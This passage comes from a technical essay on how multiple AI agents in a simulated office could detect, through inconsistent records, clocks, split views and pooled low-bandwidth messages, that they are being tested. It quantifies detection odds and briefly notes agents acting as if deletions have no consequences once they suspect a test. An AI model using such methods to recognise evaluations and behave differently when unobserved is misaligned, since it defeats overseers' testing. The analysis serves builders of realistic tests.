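| Sequential consistency | a b c, a c b or c a b | Yes |
| Causal consistency | a b c, a c b or c a b | No |

Linearizability is the strictest of these consistency models. Herlihy and Wing define it in *Linearizability* as the illusion that each operation takes effect instantaneously at some point between its start and its end. In the example, each agent finished posting its message before the next agent began, so only one order is possible. Causal consistency preserves only the order of causally related events. Every agent must see the approval before the payment, but the board meeting can come before, between or after them, and its position can differ from agent to agent. Sequential consistency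 allows the same three orders but requires all agents to see the same one.

Suppose the customer-service agent saw messages in the order a, b, c and the scheduling agent saw them in the order c, a, b. Those views contradict each other if the message channel is presented as a single numbered list, but not if it guarantees only causal consistency. An agent that saw the payment before the approval has seen an order that all three models forbid. But some firms pay first and approve afterwards, so the agent can't know this until it learns from the invoice agent that the approval came first.

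Simulators can easily scramble the order of messages. Many agents run in parallel to save time, and the simulator may keep a separate message queue for each. Two posts that arrive almost together can enter two queues in opposite orders. Causal consistency allows this. It is worse if the simulator merges the work of parallel agents by sorting posts on a key such as the sender's name, because this can put a reply ahead of the message it answers.

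Timestamps can contradict each other in the same way. Lamport's clock condition requires that if a → b, a must have an earlier timestamp than b. Suppose the purchasing agent's copy of the approval is stamped 10:06 and the invoice agent's copy of the payment is stamped 10:02. Each time is plausible on its own, but they can't both be right if the approval led to the payment. However, an earlier timestamp doesn't prove that one event influenced another, because the condition allows concurrent events to have any logical times.

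A simulator breaks the clock condition if it keeps a separate clock for each view. For example, it might advance an agent's clock by one minute each time that agent acts. After 200 actions, the invoice agent's clock is 3 hours and 20 minutes ahead of the clock of a colleague that has done nothing. A text generator also causes the fault when it writes a date into a document without using any clock.

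Real clocks are also imperfect, so a small reversal is weak evidence. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than one part in a million. Two such clocks would drift apart by at most 0.17 seconds a day, and without correction would need almost four years to reach the four-minute gap in the example. However, real offices also have clocks that were set wrong, which could produce a gap that large immediately.

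Lamport also described a fault that can arise when people communicate outside the system. Someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the call. Lamport showed that no algorithm can guarantee the right order if it uses only events inside the system.

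A simulated office has this problem whenever its file store and message channel are separate programs. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a new price list and tells the invoice agent that it is ready, but the invoice agent opens the list and finds the old prices. The file store has not broken causal consistency by its own records, since those do not include the message. But the two agents know that the save came before the read. Their conversation has created an order that the simulator must respect, so a simulator that was consistent enough for agents that didn't communicate may no longer be. Linearizability avoids this fault. Viotti and Vukolić note that a system made of linearizable parts is itself linearizable, so the office is linearizable if both the store and the channel are.

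### Two agents with the same assignment

Duplication is the opposite fault, where details that should differ are the same. For example, the invoice agent and the purchasing agent may each have a message from the finance director giving it sole responsibility for paying invoice 118. Two customer-service agents may discover that they have the same employee number.

These records contradict the rule that something can have only one holder at a time, which computer scientists call mutual exclusion. Lamport used it as his main example. In his version, a process that holds a resource must release it before another process can receive it. Each process sends its request to all the others, and takes the resource only when its request is the earliest and it has received a message from every other process since sending it. Without some such check, two processes can each receive a valid-looking grant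 for the same resource.

A simulator that writes assignments one agent at a time has no check for duplicates unless its builder adds one. It may fill in the same template for two agents, or ask a text generator for a "unique" number without keeping a list of numbers already used. A more obvious fault can occur when a builder runs the same scenario several times in parallel and the runs share a message channel by mistake. An invoice agent can then meet another invoice agent with the same name, desk and unfinished work.

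A late update can explain some duplicates, because the previous holder of an assignment may not know it was handed over. It is a poor explanation when two employees have supposedly shared a number for six years.

### Histories that are consistent one at a time

A simulator could avoid every fault that an agent can find alone and still show each agent a different office. Security researchers have studied the same situation in untrusted storage servers. *Verifying the Consistency of Remote Untrusted Services with Conflict-Free Operations* (Cachin and Ohrimenko, 2018) describes a forking attack, in which the server omits some clients' operations from its responses to others. The clients do not know what the others have done, so they cannot notice the omissions.

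*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) calls this a split-view attack and explains why checks between one client and the server can never rule it out. The server can keep a separate log for each client and run each one honestly, so every client's checks succeed. Similarly, if a simulator maintained a complete and consistent office for each agent, no agent could find the contradictions between those offices alone, whatever tests it ran.

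Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, accepted that users can't always detect a misbehaving server at once, so they proposed a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. If the server delays one user from seeing even a single change by another, those two users never see each other's changes again. Later work calls this fork-linearizability. *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* (2015) defines it by two conditions: every client sees a linearizable history that includes all its own operations, and if two clients see the same operation, they have seen the same history before it.

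Some protocols enforce this with a hash chain. Each new entry contains a short code, or hash, computed from everything before it, and the client that writes the entry signs it. Suppose an untrusted server hides the payment, b, from the scheduling agent. Later the invoice agent posts a message, d, whose hash covers both a and b. If the server showed d to the scheduling agent, the hash would not match the history that agent has seen. The server must therefore also hide d and everything the invoice agent does afterwards.

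*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that clients can detect such a fork through a lightweight mechanism outside the server's control. Cachin and Ohrimenko suggest that clients occasionally exchange a message over a low-bandwidth channel. Because one hash represents a whole history, even a very short message can be enough to reveal the fork.

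Security engineers call these exchanges gossip. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that hardly anyone has deployed it, partly because earlier proposals required either communication among many participants or major changes to internet infrastructure. In their own design, a few independent witnesses sign the server's latest checkpoint after confirming that it extends the previous ones. Clients collect the signatures, so they don't need to talk to each other. In the simulated office, a manager agent that reads everyone's reports could play a similar role. It could compare the reports even if the builder has stopped the other agents from messaging one another.

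The simulation resembles an untrusted server in the ways that matter most for detection, because one program controls what every agent sees, each view can be flawless, and only communication reveals the differences. Ford (2019) explains in *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* that an attacker who controls the network can keep groups of computers ignorant of each other's version of events for an arbitrarily long time. The honest computers detect the split only when their messages finally get through. In the office, two departments that never exchange messages could likewise work from contradictory records for a whole session without noticing.

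The comparison with Ford's system fails because an agent's report doesn't prove what the agent saw. In Ford's system, a computer that signs two different messages with the same sequence number produces evidence against itself that anyone can check. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a formal model of public logs with the same property, in which every violation leaves evidence that identifies the culprit and that nobody can feasibly fabricate. But an agent that reports a Wednesday meeting in its calendar may have misread the entry, remembered it wrongly or made it up, and a third agent can't tell these cases from a faulty simulator.

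False reports of mismatches can greatly weaken this evidence, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose two agents' records differ in 5% of tests and 0.5% of real offices, so that a proven mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that in 5% of all sessions, an agent mistakenly reports a mismatch. Agents would then report mismatches in 9.75% of tests and about 5.5% of real offices, and the ratio would drop to 1.8. An agent that reopens the file and quotes it exactly makes fewer mistakes, but the quotation is unsigned, so the other agent can't verify it from the message alone.

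Ford handles conflicting accounts by postponing judgement. If two computers have different records of a message, neither should accuse the other until it has obtained the signed originals, since a third computer may have sent them different messages. Agents can also postpone judgement, but they have no signed originals to check.

Simulators also differ from attackers in that nothing in an ordinary simulator keeps two views apart once they have forked. It may refresh both calendars an hour later, and agents that compare them after that will find no difference. This helps the builder, although an agent that noted the old entry in a message or a file still has a record of it. But an attacker takes care to hide a fork, while a simulator that split the agents' views by accident may reveal the split in the next message it delivers.

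Some branches in a history are legitimate. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for verifying records of conversations with language models, in which users often start a new branch by editing an old question or asking for a new answer. The system records these branches as normal. It treats a history as forked only when a server shows a user's devices incompatible versions of the whole account, which the devices detect by exchanging signed summaries. Builders also create branches when they save the state of a simulated office at noon and run the afternoon several times. These branches can differ in any way, provided that no agent in one can read something from another.

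### How the risk grows with the number of agents

The chance that a session contains at least one contradiction depends on what the simulator gets wrong. Suppose N agents share k facts, such as the date of a meeting or the terms of a contract, and the simulator gives each agent its own copy of each fact. Let η be the chance that a given copy is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent. All Nk copies are right with probability (1 − η)^(Nk), so

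P(at least one wrong copy) = 1 − (1 − η)^(Nk)

When Nkη is small, this risk is close to Nkη, so doubling the number of agents roughly doubles it. With two or more agents, a wrong copy of a fact disagrees with at least one other copy unless all the others have the same error, which is rare enough to ignore here. If some agents can't open some files, Nk becomes the total number of copies, counting only facts that at least two agents can see.

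Other errors belong to pairs of agents. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has k things to compare, and each comparison independently fails with probability π, then

P(at least one failed comparison) = 1 − (1 − π)^(kN(N−1)/2)

While this risk is small, it grows roughly with the square of N. The table uses k = 20, η = 0.00005 and π = 0.0001, which are invented rates that give the same risk for two agents.

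| Agents | Pairs | Errors per view | Errors per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 | 300 | 2.5% | 45% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 4.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.5% | above 99.9% |

The risk of a contradiction reaches 50% at about 27 agents if errors arise between pairs of agents' views, but only at about 693 if they arise within individual views. A builder who tries the simulator with two agents can't tell from that trial which case to expect in a test with fifty.

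Most of the faults described so far are in individual agents' views. A folder that the simulator failed to refresh, a clock that runs ahead and a contract that the text generator wrote separately for one agent each make one agent's view differ from all the others. Details that a language model invents on request do the same, although the error rate can be far higher. If a model gives the usual answer to an unplanned question 95% of the time, and ten agents ask it separately, there is a 40% chance that they don't all get the same answer.

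A simulator can make separate errors for each pair of agents when each pair has its own records to compare. For example, it may write the two sides of every private conversation separately, or produce separate handover notes for the agents giving up and taking over a task. Each new agent then adds a new set of records with every existing agent.

Random duplicates behave the same way, as in the birthday problem. If the simulator gives each agent a random four-digit employee number, any two agents match with probability 1/10,000, which is the π in the table. Fifty agents then have a 12% chance of at least one duplicate. If each agent has twenty such numbers of different kinds, the chance is 91%. These figures assume that every number is equally likely. The chance that two agents match is the sum of the squares of the numbers' probabilities, which is lowest when all are equal. If a text generator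 produced one particular number 5% of the time, fifty agents would have a 75% chance of a duplicate employee number.

The risk from accidental splits into parallel runs levels off as agents are added, so neither formula applies. Suppose 1% of sessions split into two runs, and each agent lands in one at random. When a session splits, two agents land in different runs half the time, so their risk is 0.5%. Ten agents would almost certainly be divided, which brings the risk to nearly 1%, and adding more agents can't raise it above 1%.

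Counting pairs of agents greatly overstates the risk of contradictions from errors in individual agents' views. If each agent's copy of a fact is wrong with probability η = 0.00005, two copies disagree with probability of about 2η, or 0.0001. A builder who multiplies this mismatch rate by 20 facts and 1,225 pairs, and assumes that the comparisons are independent, will predict contradictions in 91% of sessions with fifty agents. The true figure is 4.9%, because one wrong copy disagrees with all 49 others and so the comparisons are not independent.

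Both cases average 2.45 mismatches per session. If the errors belong to pairs, most sessions contain a few scattered mismatches. If they belong to individual views, about 95% of sessions contain none, and the remaining 5% contain around 50 each, nearly all involving the same agent. The builder therefore can't predict from the mismatch rate alone how often a large group will find a contradiction. The builder also has to record which agents disagree in each session and whether all the mismatches involve the same agent.

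## Ordinary inconsistency in real systems and the risk of false alarms

Records in real offices often contradict each other, so a mismatch is rarely proof of a test. When two calendars disagree about a meeting, somebody may have moved it an hour ago and only one calendar has updated. The calendars may also use different time zones. An all-day entry stored as midnight on Wednesday in London can appear on Tuesday in New York. How strongly a mismatch suggests a test depends on how often real systems produce the same mismatch.

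### Why real records disagree

Large services keep several copies of their data so that users can read from a nearby copy faster and the data survives if one copy fails. Many also use a cache, a temporary copy of recently read data. When somebody changes the original, readers get the old value until the service updates or deletes the cached copy.

Narayanareddy and Pozniansky (2025), in *How Uber Serves over 150 Million Reads per Second from Integrated Cache*, describe how Uber's cache can hold out-of-date data. The process that updates the cache usually runs less than a second behind the database, but it can fall further behind when it restarts. If an update never reaches the cache, the old value stays there until it expires, by default after five minutes. The service may also refill the cache from a database copy that is out of date. Dropbox's *Meet Chrono, our scalable, consistent metadata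 caching solution* (2024) adds that a server can crash after writing new data to storage but before writing it to the cache.

A cache can return a value that is long out of date. In Narayanareddy and Pozniansky's example, a program reads a record that nobody has changed for a year, which puts the record in the cache. The program then changes the record, but the update to the cache fails. Everyone who reads the cached copy gets the year-old value until that copy expires. A cache can also store the fact that a file does not exist, so a file created a minute ago may be missing for one reader and present for another.

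Clock errors are usually smaller. *Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) reports that 99.9% of Facebook's web servers had clocks within 35 milliseconds of the true time in August 2015. But two agents that ask each other the time can't measure a difference that small, because they don't know how long the answer took to arrive. Their estimate can be wrong by up to half the time between question and answer, which is 10 seconds if the exchange takes 20.

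### How often real systems disagree

Lu and colleagues studied TAO, the store that holds Facebook's social graph. For twelve days they logged every request to one in a million objects, more than 2.7 billion requests. They looked for read results that would be impossible in a linearizable system, where every change takes effect everywhere at once. They found 3,628 in 937 million reads of vertices, such as posts and users (about 1 in 258,000), and 12,731 in 1,818 million reads of edges, such as a user's "like" of a post (about 1 in 143,000). These counts are lower bounds because the researchers excluded any result that a clock error could explain.

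The averages are low partly because people read data far more often than they change it. Only about 1 in 450 operations on vertices was a change, and a record that nobody changes can't be out of date. Likes, which change constantly, caused about 60% of the anomalies in edges.

Facebook also sends the same read to every copy at once and counts how often the answers differ, which is closer to what agents do when they compare views. After an incident that delayed updates across the whole site, this rate settled at about 10% for photo comments. An agent that knew only the ordinary rate could easily have mistaken that day for a test.

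*RAMP-TAO* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2021) measured a different fault in the same store. When a program changes several items together, a reader sometimes sees only some of the changes. This affected 6,433 of 10.1 million batches of reads, or about 1 in 1,500. The load imitated production traffic but ran on test machines with artificial failures. The rate of those failures was an upper bound on the real one, so the fault is probably rarer in production.

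Rates of inconsistency are much higher in tests designed to provoke it. Freitas, Leitão and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing the Consistency of Online Services*, placed three programs in Oregon, Tokyo and Ireland and ran 8,183 tests on four services. In one kind of test, all three programs posted at almost the same moment and then read the result repeatedly. In up to 85% of these tests on Google+, two programs each saw a post that the other did not, but this never happened on Blogger.

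| What was compared | Conditions | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of vertices in TAO, Lu and colleagues | Ordinary traffic | 0.0004% of reads |
| Reads of edges in TAO, Lu and colleagues | Ordinary traffic | 0.0007% of reads |
| Items changed together in TAO, Cheng and colleagues | Imitated traffic, artificial failures | 0.06% of batches |
| Versions of an Amazon shopping cart, cited by Lu and colleagues | Ordinary traffic, 24 hours | 0.06% of requests |
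| All copies of photo comments, Lu and colleagues | After an incident | About 10% of requests |
| Posts on Google+, Freitas and colleagues | Simultaneous posts | Up to 85% of tests |
| Posts on Blogger, Freitas and colleagues | Simultaneous posts | 0% of tests |

The rows measure different things and don't rank the services, but they show that there is no single "real mismatch rate" for an agent to know. The rate depends on the system, how recently the record changed and whether something has broken that day. It also changes over the years. Meta (2022) reports that by one measure TAO's cache consistency rose from 99.9999% to 99.99999999%, which cut the inconsistent share from one in a million to one in ten billion. None of these studies covers calendars or spreadsheets that people update by hand, which probably disagree far more often than copies in a database.

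### Mismatches that real systems almost never produce

Delayed updates leave a recognisable pattern. The record changed recently, the wrong value used to be right, and the disagreement disappears if the readers wait. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 45% of the faults disappeared when the reader tried again within a few seconds. The rest lasted up to 13 seconds, and even in their worst-case runs none lasted beyond 30 seconds. At Uber's default setting, the effect of a failed update would last at most five minutes.

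A mismatch that doesn't fit this pattern is much stronger evidence of a test. Two examples are the contract whose copies share a version number but differ in their terms, and the payment stamped four minutes before its approval. Four minutes is far longer than the 35 milliseconds that Lu and colleagues measured, although a badly set clock could still explain it.

A contradiction in login data should surprise an agent much more than one in a count of likes, because Facebook's engineers avoid ordinary TAO reads where a stale answer would do harm. The login system requests a stricter kind of read, and passwords are kept in a separate linearizable store.

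But "almost never" depends on which part of a system the agent can see. Lu and colleagues found no case, in 1,818 million reads of edges, of users failing to see their own latest change. Freitas and colleagues read Facebook's news feed from outside, and in 99% of tests at least one program couldn't see a post of its own. The feed returns only a selection of posts likely to interest the user, which probably explains most of the difference. In Facebook Groups, when one user wrote two posts within the same second, everyone saw them in reverse order. An agent might mistake either behaviour for a sign of a careless simulation.

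An incomplete record can also make normal behavior look impossible. Lu and colleagues at first found reads that, for hours, returned values nobody seemed to have written. When they checked the main database, they found the writes that their own log had missed. An agent that never saw an edit to a contract, or has forgotten it, would likewise wrongly conclude that nobody had made it.

An agent can't conclude that a contradiction never happens in real offices just because it hasn't seen one there. If it has seen none in 1,000 independent real sessions, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the same contradiction appears in 2% of tests, the agent can safely assume a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of a test.

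### When a simulated office is too consistent

Agents can also learn from comparisons that agree. Suppose a share p of comparisons disagree in real use and a share s disagree in the simulator. Each mismatch adds ln(s/p) to the evidence for a test, and each agreement adds ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]. If s = p, both terms are zero, and the agents learn nothing however many mismatches they find.

When mismatches are rare and independent, their number K approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With n comparisons, its average is λ_real = np in real use and λ_test = ns in a test. The probability of K mismatches is e^(−λ)λ^K/K!. Dividing the probability in a test by the probability in real use and taking the logarithm gives

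ℓ(K) = K ln(λ_test/λ_real) − (λ_test − λ_real)

In a test K averages λ_test, so the average evidence is

D(test‖real) = λ_test ln(λ_test/λ_real) − λ_test + λ_real

If the mismatch rate in a real office were 1% (an invented figure), 1,000 comparisons would show ten mismatches on average. A simulator with a rate of 2% would show 20 on average, and the average evidence for a simulation would be 20 ln 2 − 10 = 3.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of evidence for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.) A simulator with no mismatches at all would yield 10 nats, because a real office would show none in 1,000 comparisons only about once in 22,000 sessions.

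| Simulator's mismatch rate | Average mismatches | Average evidence for a test | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10.0 nats | 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 1.5 nats | 4.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 20 | 3.9 nats | 48 |
| 3% | 30 | 13.0 nats | 420,000 |

A perfectly consistent simulated office can be easier to recognise than one with twice the normal number of errors. Too many errors give as much evidence of simulation as none at all when the simulator's error rate is e (about 2.72) times the real rate, which is 2.7% if the real rate is 1%.

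The evidence from perfect consistency, in nats, equals the number of mismatches expected in a real office's records, so it is large only where real records are messy. At TAO's mismatch rate for vertices, agents would need about 2.6 million comparisons to collect 10 nats. They would also have to count the matches, and although an agent notices a contradiction when it finds one, it has no reason to record matches.

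Real mismatches also tend to come in bursts, as Facebook's photo comments did, whereas the Poisson formula applies to mismatches that occur independently. Suppose a real office has a mismatch rate of 10% during incidents, which affect one session in ten, and no mismatches otherwise. The average rate is still 1%, but nine in ten real sessions are perfectly consistent, so perfect consistency provides only ln(1/0.9) = 0.1 nats of evidence that a session is simulated, instead of 10.

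### When agents don't know the real rate

The calculation assumes that the agents know how often mismatches occur in real offices. A language model's training data probably contains many complaints about calendars that fail to synchronise, but few measurements of how often this happens. Suppose the agents think that half of all real offices are tidy, with a mismatch rate of 0.1%, and half are untidy, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is again 1%. A thousand comparisons without a mismatch now provide 1.7 nats of evidence, because a tidy office would often produce the same result. Twenty mismatches provide 0.7 nats, because an untidy office would often produce that many.

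Agents that are sure of the wrong rate do worse. If they believe that real offices have a rate of 1%, but the real office they work in has a rate of 2%, they will collect an average of 3.9 nats of false evidence per 1,000 comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons, they will have about 39 nats and be practically certain that a real office is a test. More data makes this error worse, and so does adding agents who share the belief.

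### Starting odds and false alarms in groups

The amount of evidence agents need depends on how common they expect tests to be. An agent that expects one session in ten to be a test starts with odds of 1 to 9. It needs ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence to reach even odds, and ln 9 + ln 99 = 6.8 nats to reach 99%. The perfectly consistent simulator raises its estimate to 99.96%.

The simulator with a 2% mismatch rate is harder to judge, because the number of mismatches varies from session to session. To reach even odds that it is in a test, the agent needs at least 18 mismatches in 1,000 comparisons, which happens in 70% of tests and 1.4% of real sessions. To be 99% sure, it needs at least 25, which happens in only 16% of tests. If the agent expects one session in a hundred to be a test, instead of one in ten, it needs at least 22 mismatches for even odds, which happens in 36% of tests.

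Larger groups need more reports before they conclude that a session is a test, because more agents will notice more oddities even in real use. Suppose each agent reports an average of 0.2 oddities per session in real use and 0.4 in tests, and all reports are independent. One group declares a test whenever it has heard at least three reports, regardless of how many agents it has. Another uses the formula for ℓ(K), again expecting one session in ten to be a test.

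| Agents | Average reports in real use | Real sessions with three or more reports | Reports needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 32% | 7 |
| 50 | 10 | 99.7% | 18 |

With 50 agents, the first group mistakes nearly every real office for a test because it leaves out the formula's second term. That term accounts for the agents that found nothing odd, and here it subtracts 0.2 nats for every agent in the group. Without it, suspicion would rise with group size even in a real office, so a builder who sees that rise can't conclude that larger groups detect the simulation better. A large group that wrongly decides its office is simulated may also act as if its payments and deletions had no consequences.

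Agents are more likely to post a contradiction than to post that two calendars agree, so the number of comparisons is easy to overlook. A manager agent that hears of three mismatches doesn't know how many comparisons were made. If the mismatch rate in real systems is 1%, three mismatches in 30 comparisons is ten times the normal rate, which would suggest a simulation. Three in 3,000 is a tenth of the normal rate, which would also suggest a simulation, because the records are too consistent.

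## What bandwidth and the pattern of communication change

The formulas for pooled evidence assume unlimited bandwidth, where bandwidth is the number of bits about their observations that agents can exchange before they must act. A tight limit does little to stop agents from pooling private cues. Comparison cues vary in how many bits they need. Ten bits can be enough to expose a contradiction in a record that both agents know to check, but thousands may not be enough to reveal a slightly raised mismatch rate.

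### One bit from each agent

Suppose that each agent in the simulated office may send only one bit, with 1 meaning "more like a test" and 0 meaning "more like real use". Its score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and averages δ/2 in tests and −δ/2 in real use. The agent sends 1 if its score is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(δ/2) in tests and Φ(−δ/2) in real use. When δ is small, these probabilities differ by about δ/√(2π), so the average number of 1s among N agents differs by Nδ/√(2π). The standard deviation of that number is about √N/2, because each bit is close to a fair coin toss. Dividing the first by the second gives

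d′ with one bit each ≈ δ√N × √(2/π) = 0.80 δ√N

Information is proportional to the square of d′, so a one-bit message keeps 2/π of it, or 64%. Using π/2 (1.57) times as many agents offsets the loss. For δ = 0.2 and 100 agents, d′ falls from 2.00 to 1.60 and AUC from 0.92 to 0.87. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the group detects 48% of tests instead of 64%. Increasing the group to 157 agents would restore its original performance.

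When an agent reduces its score to one bit, a poor cut-off can lose more information than the compression itself. According to *One-bit Decentralized Detection with a Rao Test for Multisensor Fusion* (2013), zero is the best cut-off for weak signals in normal noise and in several other symmetric kinds of noise. Agents in an office may set a higher one. If each agent reports only when its score is more than 2 standard deviations above zero, the bit keeps just 13% of the information, even if everyone correctly treats silence as a 0. Errors in the reports also lose information. If a tenth of the bits are wrong, the share that survives at the best cut-off drops from 64% to 41%.

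A high cut-off suits rare cues that are conclusive on their own. An agent that reads an error message naming the simulator can pass on everything that matters in one bit, if the other agents know that the bit means it saw such a message.

Adding a few bits to a report recovers most of the information that a one-bit report loses. For weak, normally distributed evidence, the best two-bit report keeps 88% of the information and the best three-bit report keeps 97%. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) similarly finds that, for a different kind of signal, fewer sensors are needed as each report gets more bits. An ordinary sentence can carry far more than three bits, so limiting message length does little to stop agents from pooling private cues.

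### Many short reports or a few detailed ones

Engineers call the study of such summaries decentralized detection. Each sensor turns its observation into one of D possible messages and sends it to a fusion centre, which decides between the hypotheses. In the office, the fusion centre could be a manager agent or any agent that reads all the reports.

In *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, Tsitsiklis (1987) worked out what sensors should send when there are many of them. With two hypotheses and one-bit messages, every sensor can compare its likelihood ratio with the same threshold, and no other arrangement makes errors fall faster as sensors are added. With M hypotheses, the group needs at most M(M − 1)/2 different rules for choosing messages. For example, if agents had to distinguish real use, a safety test and a training exercise in a symmetric case like one Tsitsiklis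 solves, a third of them should report on each possibility.

The theorem requires the observations to be independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Without that condition, finding the best rules is computationally intractable even for two sensors. The theorem also applies only to large groups, and Tsitsiklis gives an example of a small group of identical sensors that do better with different thresholds.

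Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, describe their 2003 result on how to divide a fixed number of bits among sensors. Having many sensors that send one bit each is better than having fewer that send more detail if one bit keeps more than half of the information in a full observation. They measure information by the Chernoff information, which determines how fast the overall error rate falls. This is enough because any longer message uses at least two bits and cannot carry more than the full observation, so it delivers at most half of the observation's information per bit. When the evidence is weak and normally distributed, one bit keeps 64% of the information, so one-bit sensors are best.

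The table applies this to a total budget of 100 bits, with δ = 0.2 for every agent.

| Agents reporting | Bits each | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 33 | 3 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The result assumes independent observations with the same distribution, a large total budget and a free choice of how many sensors to use. Jayaweera's *Large System Decentralized Detection Performance Under Communication Constraints* reaches a similar conclusion for sensors that share power and radio bandwidth and relay amplified readings instead of bits. A lone sensor's accuracy is limited by its observation, however much power it has, while a large group can keep improving. Reducing the number of agents that can report therefore weakens the pooling of private cues more than shortening their reports does.

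### Checking one known record

Two agents need hardly any bandwidth to find a contradiction in a record that both know to check. For example, the invoice agent only has to write "30 days" for the purchasing agent to see that its own copy of the contract has 45.

Two agents can check whether their copies of a forty-page contract are identical with one short message. Both apply the same randomly chosen function, which turns any text into a fingerprint of k bits, and one sends its result to the other. Identical copies always have the same fingerprint. Different copies have the same fingerprint with a probability of about 2^(−k), which is 1 in 1,024 for ten bits and about one in a million for twenty, regardless of the contract's length. The function is chosen at random because any fixed function with an output shorter than the text gives some pairs of different texts the same fingerprint.

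Comparing fingerprints can show that two copies of a record differ but not how, because an extra space changes a fingerprint as much as a different payment term does. If real copies of the record differ in 1 of every 50 offices, a mismatch can favor simulation by a likelihood ratio of at most 50, no matter how many bits the agents use.

### When no single record is decisive

Sometimes the contradiction is a statistical pattern across many records. The basic problem is testing against independence, which Ahlswede and Csiszár analysed in 1986. Two agents each hold n entries. In real use, their entries are correlated because both sets describe the same events. In a carelessly built simulation, a text generator has written the two sets independently, although each looks normal by itself.

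Hamad, Sarkiss and Wigger (2022), in *Benefits of Rate-Sharing for Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, use this problem as a model of alarm systems, where correlated readings are normal and independent ones mean that something has failed. If one agent may send R bits per entry and the group keeps its false-alarm rate below a fixed level, the chance of missing a test is roughly

P(miss) ≈ 2^(−n·θ(R)), where θ(R) = max I(U; Y) over all U with I(U; X) ≤ R

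Here X is the sender's entry, Y is the receiver's entry, and U is a compressed description of X. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The best message therefore gives the most information about the receiver's entries for its length.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each entry is equally likely to be yes or no. Two agents' entries agree 90% of the time in real use and half the time in a test. If the sender transmits all its entries, θ is 0.53, so every two entries cut the miss rate by slightly more than half. At R = 0.1, θ falls to 0.063. At low rates, θ(R) is close to 0.64R, so no compression scheme can get more than 0.64 bits of evidence from each bit sent, compared with 0.53 when agents read out their entries uncompressed.

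Evidence of this kind depends on communication growing with the number of entries. Han and Kobayashi studied what happens when it doesn't, and the sender has only one bit in total. Bounhar, Sarkiss and Wigger (2026), in *Distributed Detection under Stringent Resource Constraints*, summarise the best strategy. The sender checks whether its own entries look normal for real use and reports yes or no. The receiver decides that the session is real only if the answer is yes and its own entries look normal too. Shalaby and Papamarcou later proved that this strategy achieves the best possible error exponent even with more bits, as long as the number of bits per entry shrinks towards zero as n grows. That exponent is

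θ₀ = min D(π ‖ Q) over every π whose separate views match real use

where Q is the joint distribution of the two agents' entries in a test, and π is any joint distribution in which each agent's entries, taken alone, look as they do in real use. If each view in a test already looks normal alone, Q is itself one of the candidates. D(Q ‖ Q) is zero, so the exponent is zero. The same holds if the simulator merely has a slightly higher mismatch rate than a real office.

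### Why fingerprints still work

A zero exponent is consistent with the fingerprint result, in which twenty bits almost certainly reveal a difference, because the exponent measures how much the miss rate falls per entry. If two agents have 10,000 entries each and exchange a 100-bit fingerprint, they miss a difference with probability 2^(−100), but the exponent is only 0.01 bits per entry. If the number of bits grows as the square root of the number of entries, both the exponent and the miss rate go to zero.

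The theorem shows that having many records does not by itself help agents that cannot discuss much of them, though agents with little bandwidth may still notice a contradiction. When each view looks normal alone and the test's views are independent, each extra bit of communication can at best roughly halve the miss rate.

Faint patterns fall well short of that best case. Suppose that two agents' yes-or-no entries disagree 1% of the time in real use and 2% of the time in tests, and that the agents know both rates. To miss only one test in 1,000 while mistaking real use for a test 5% of the time, they must compare roughly 3,500 entries. One agent must then send the other 3,500 bits, compared with ten for a contradiction in one known record. The sender could instead split its entries into batches of 35 and send one bit per batch, showing whether the number of yeses is odd. This cuts the total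 to about 300 bits, but the agents then need more than 10,000 entries.

### Not knowing which record to compare

Agents in an unfamiliar office usually don't know where the simulator has failed. Suppose two agents share 1,000 records, and in a real office their copies of each record have a 0.1% chance of differing. A faulty simulator produces the same harmless mismatches, but it also has one record on which the copies always differ. If the agents know which record that is, a mismatch there favors simulation over a real office by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.001 = 1,000.

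If it could equally well be any of the 1,000 records, the agents must allow for harmless mismatches in all of them. When they compare M records that each have a mismatch rate of p in real use, and find K mismatches, the likelihood ratio is

P(K mismatches | test) / P(K mismatches | real) = K / (Mp)

Here Mp is 1. One mismatch leaves the odds unchanged, and three mismatches only triple them. The agents have found the same contradiction as before, but they can no longer tell it from an ordinary error.

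Comparing all the records also takes a lot of communication. One fingerprint of the whole collection would show whether anything differs, but in this example something differs in 63% of real offices too. To find the differing record, agents could fingerprint half the collection, then half of the half that differs, and so on. With 1,000 records, this takes about ten rounds if there is one mismatch, and more if there are several. Agents that instead check 20 records at random have a 2% chance of including the faulty one. They may find it more often through their work, because two agents who both handle invoice 118 will discuss it anyway. A builder can therefore expect agents to find contradictions first in the records that their tasks require them to share.

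### Few messages, and unreliable ones

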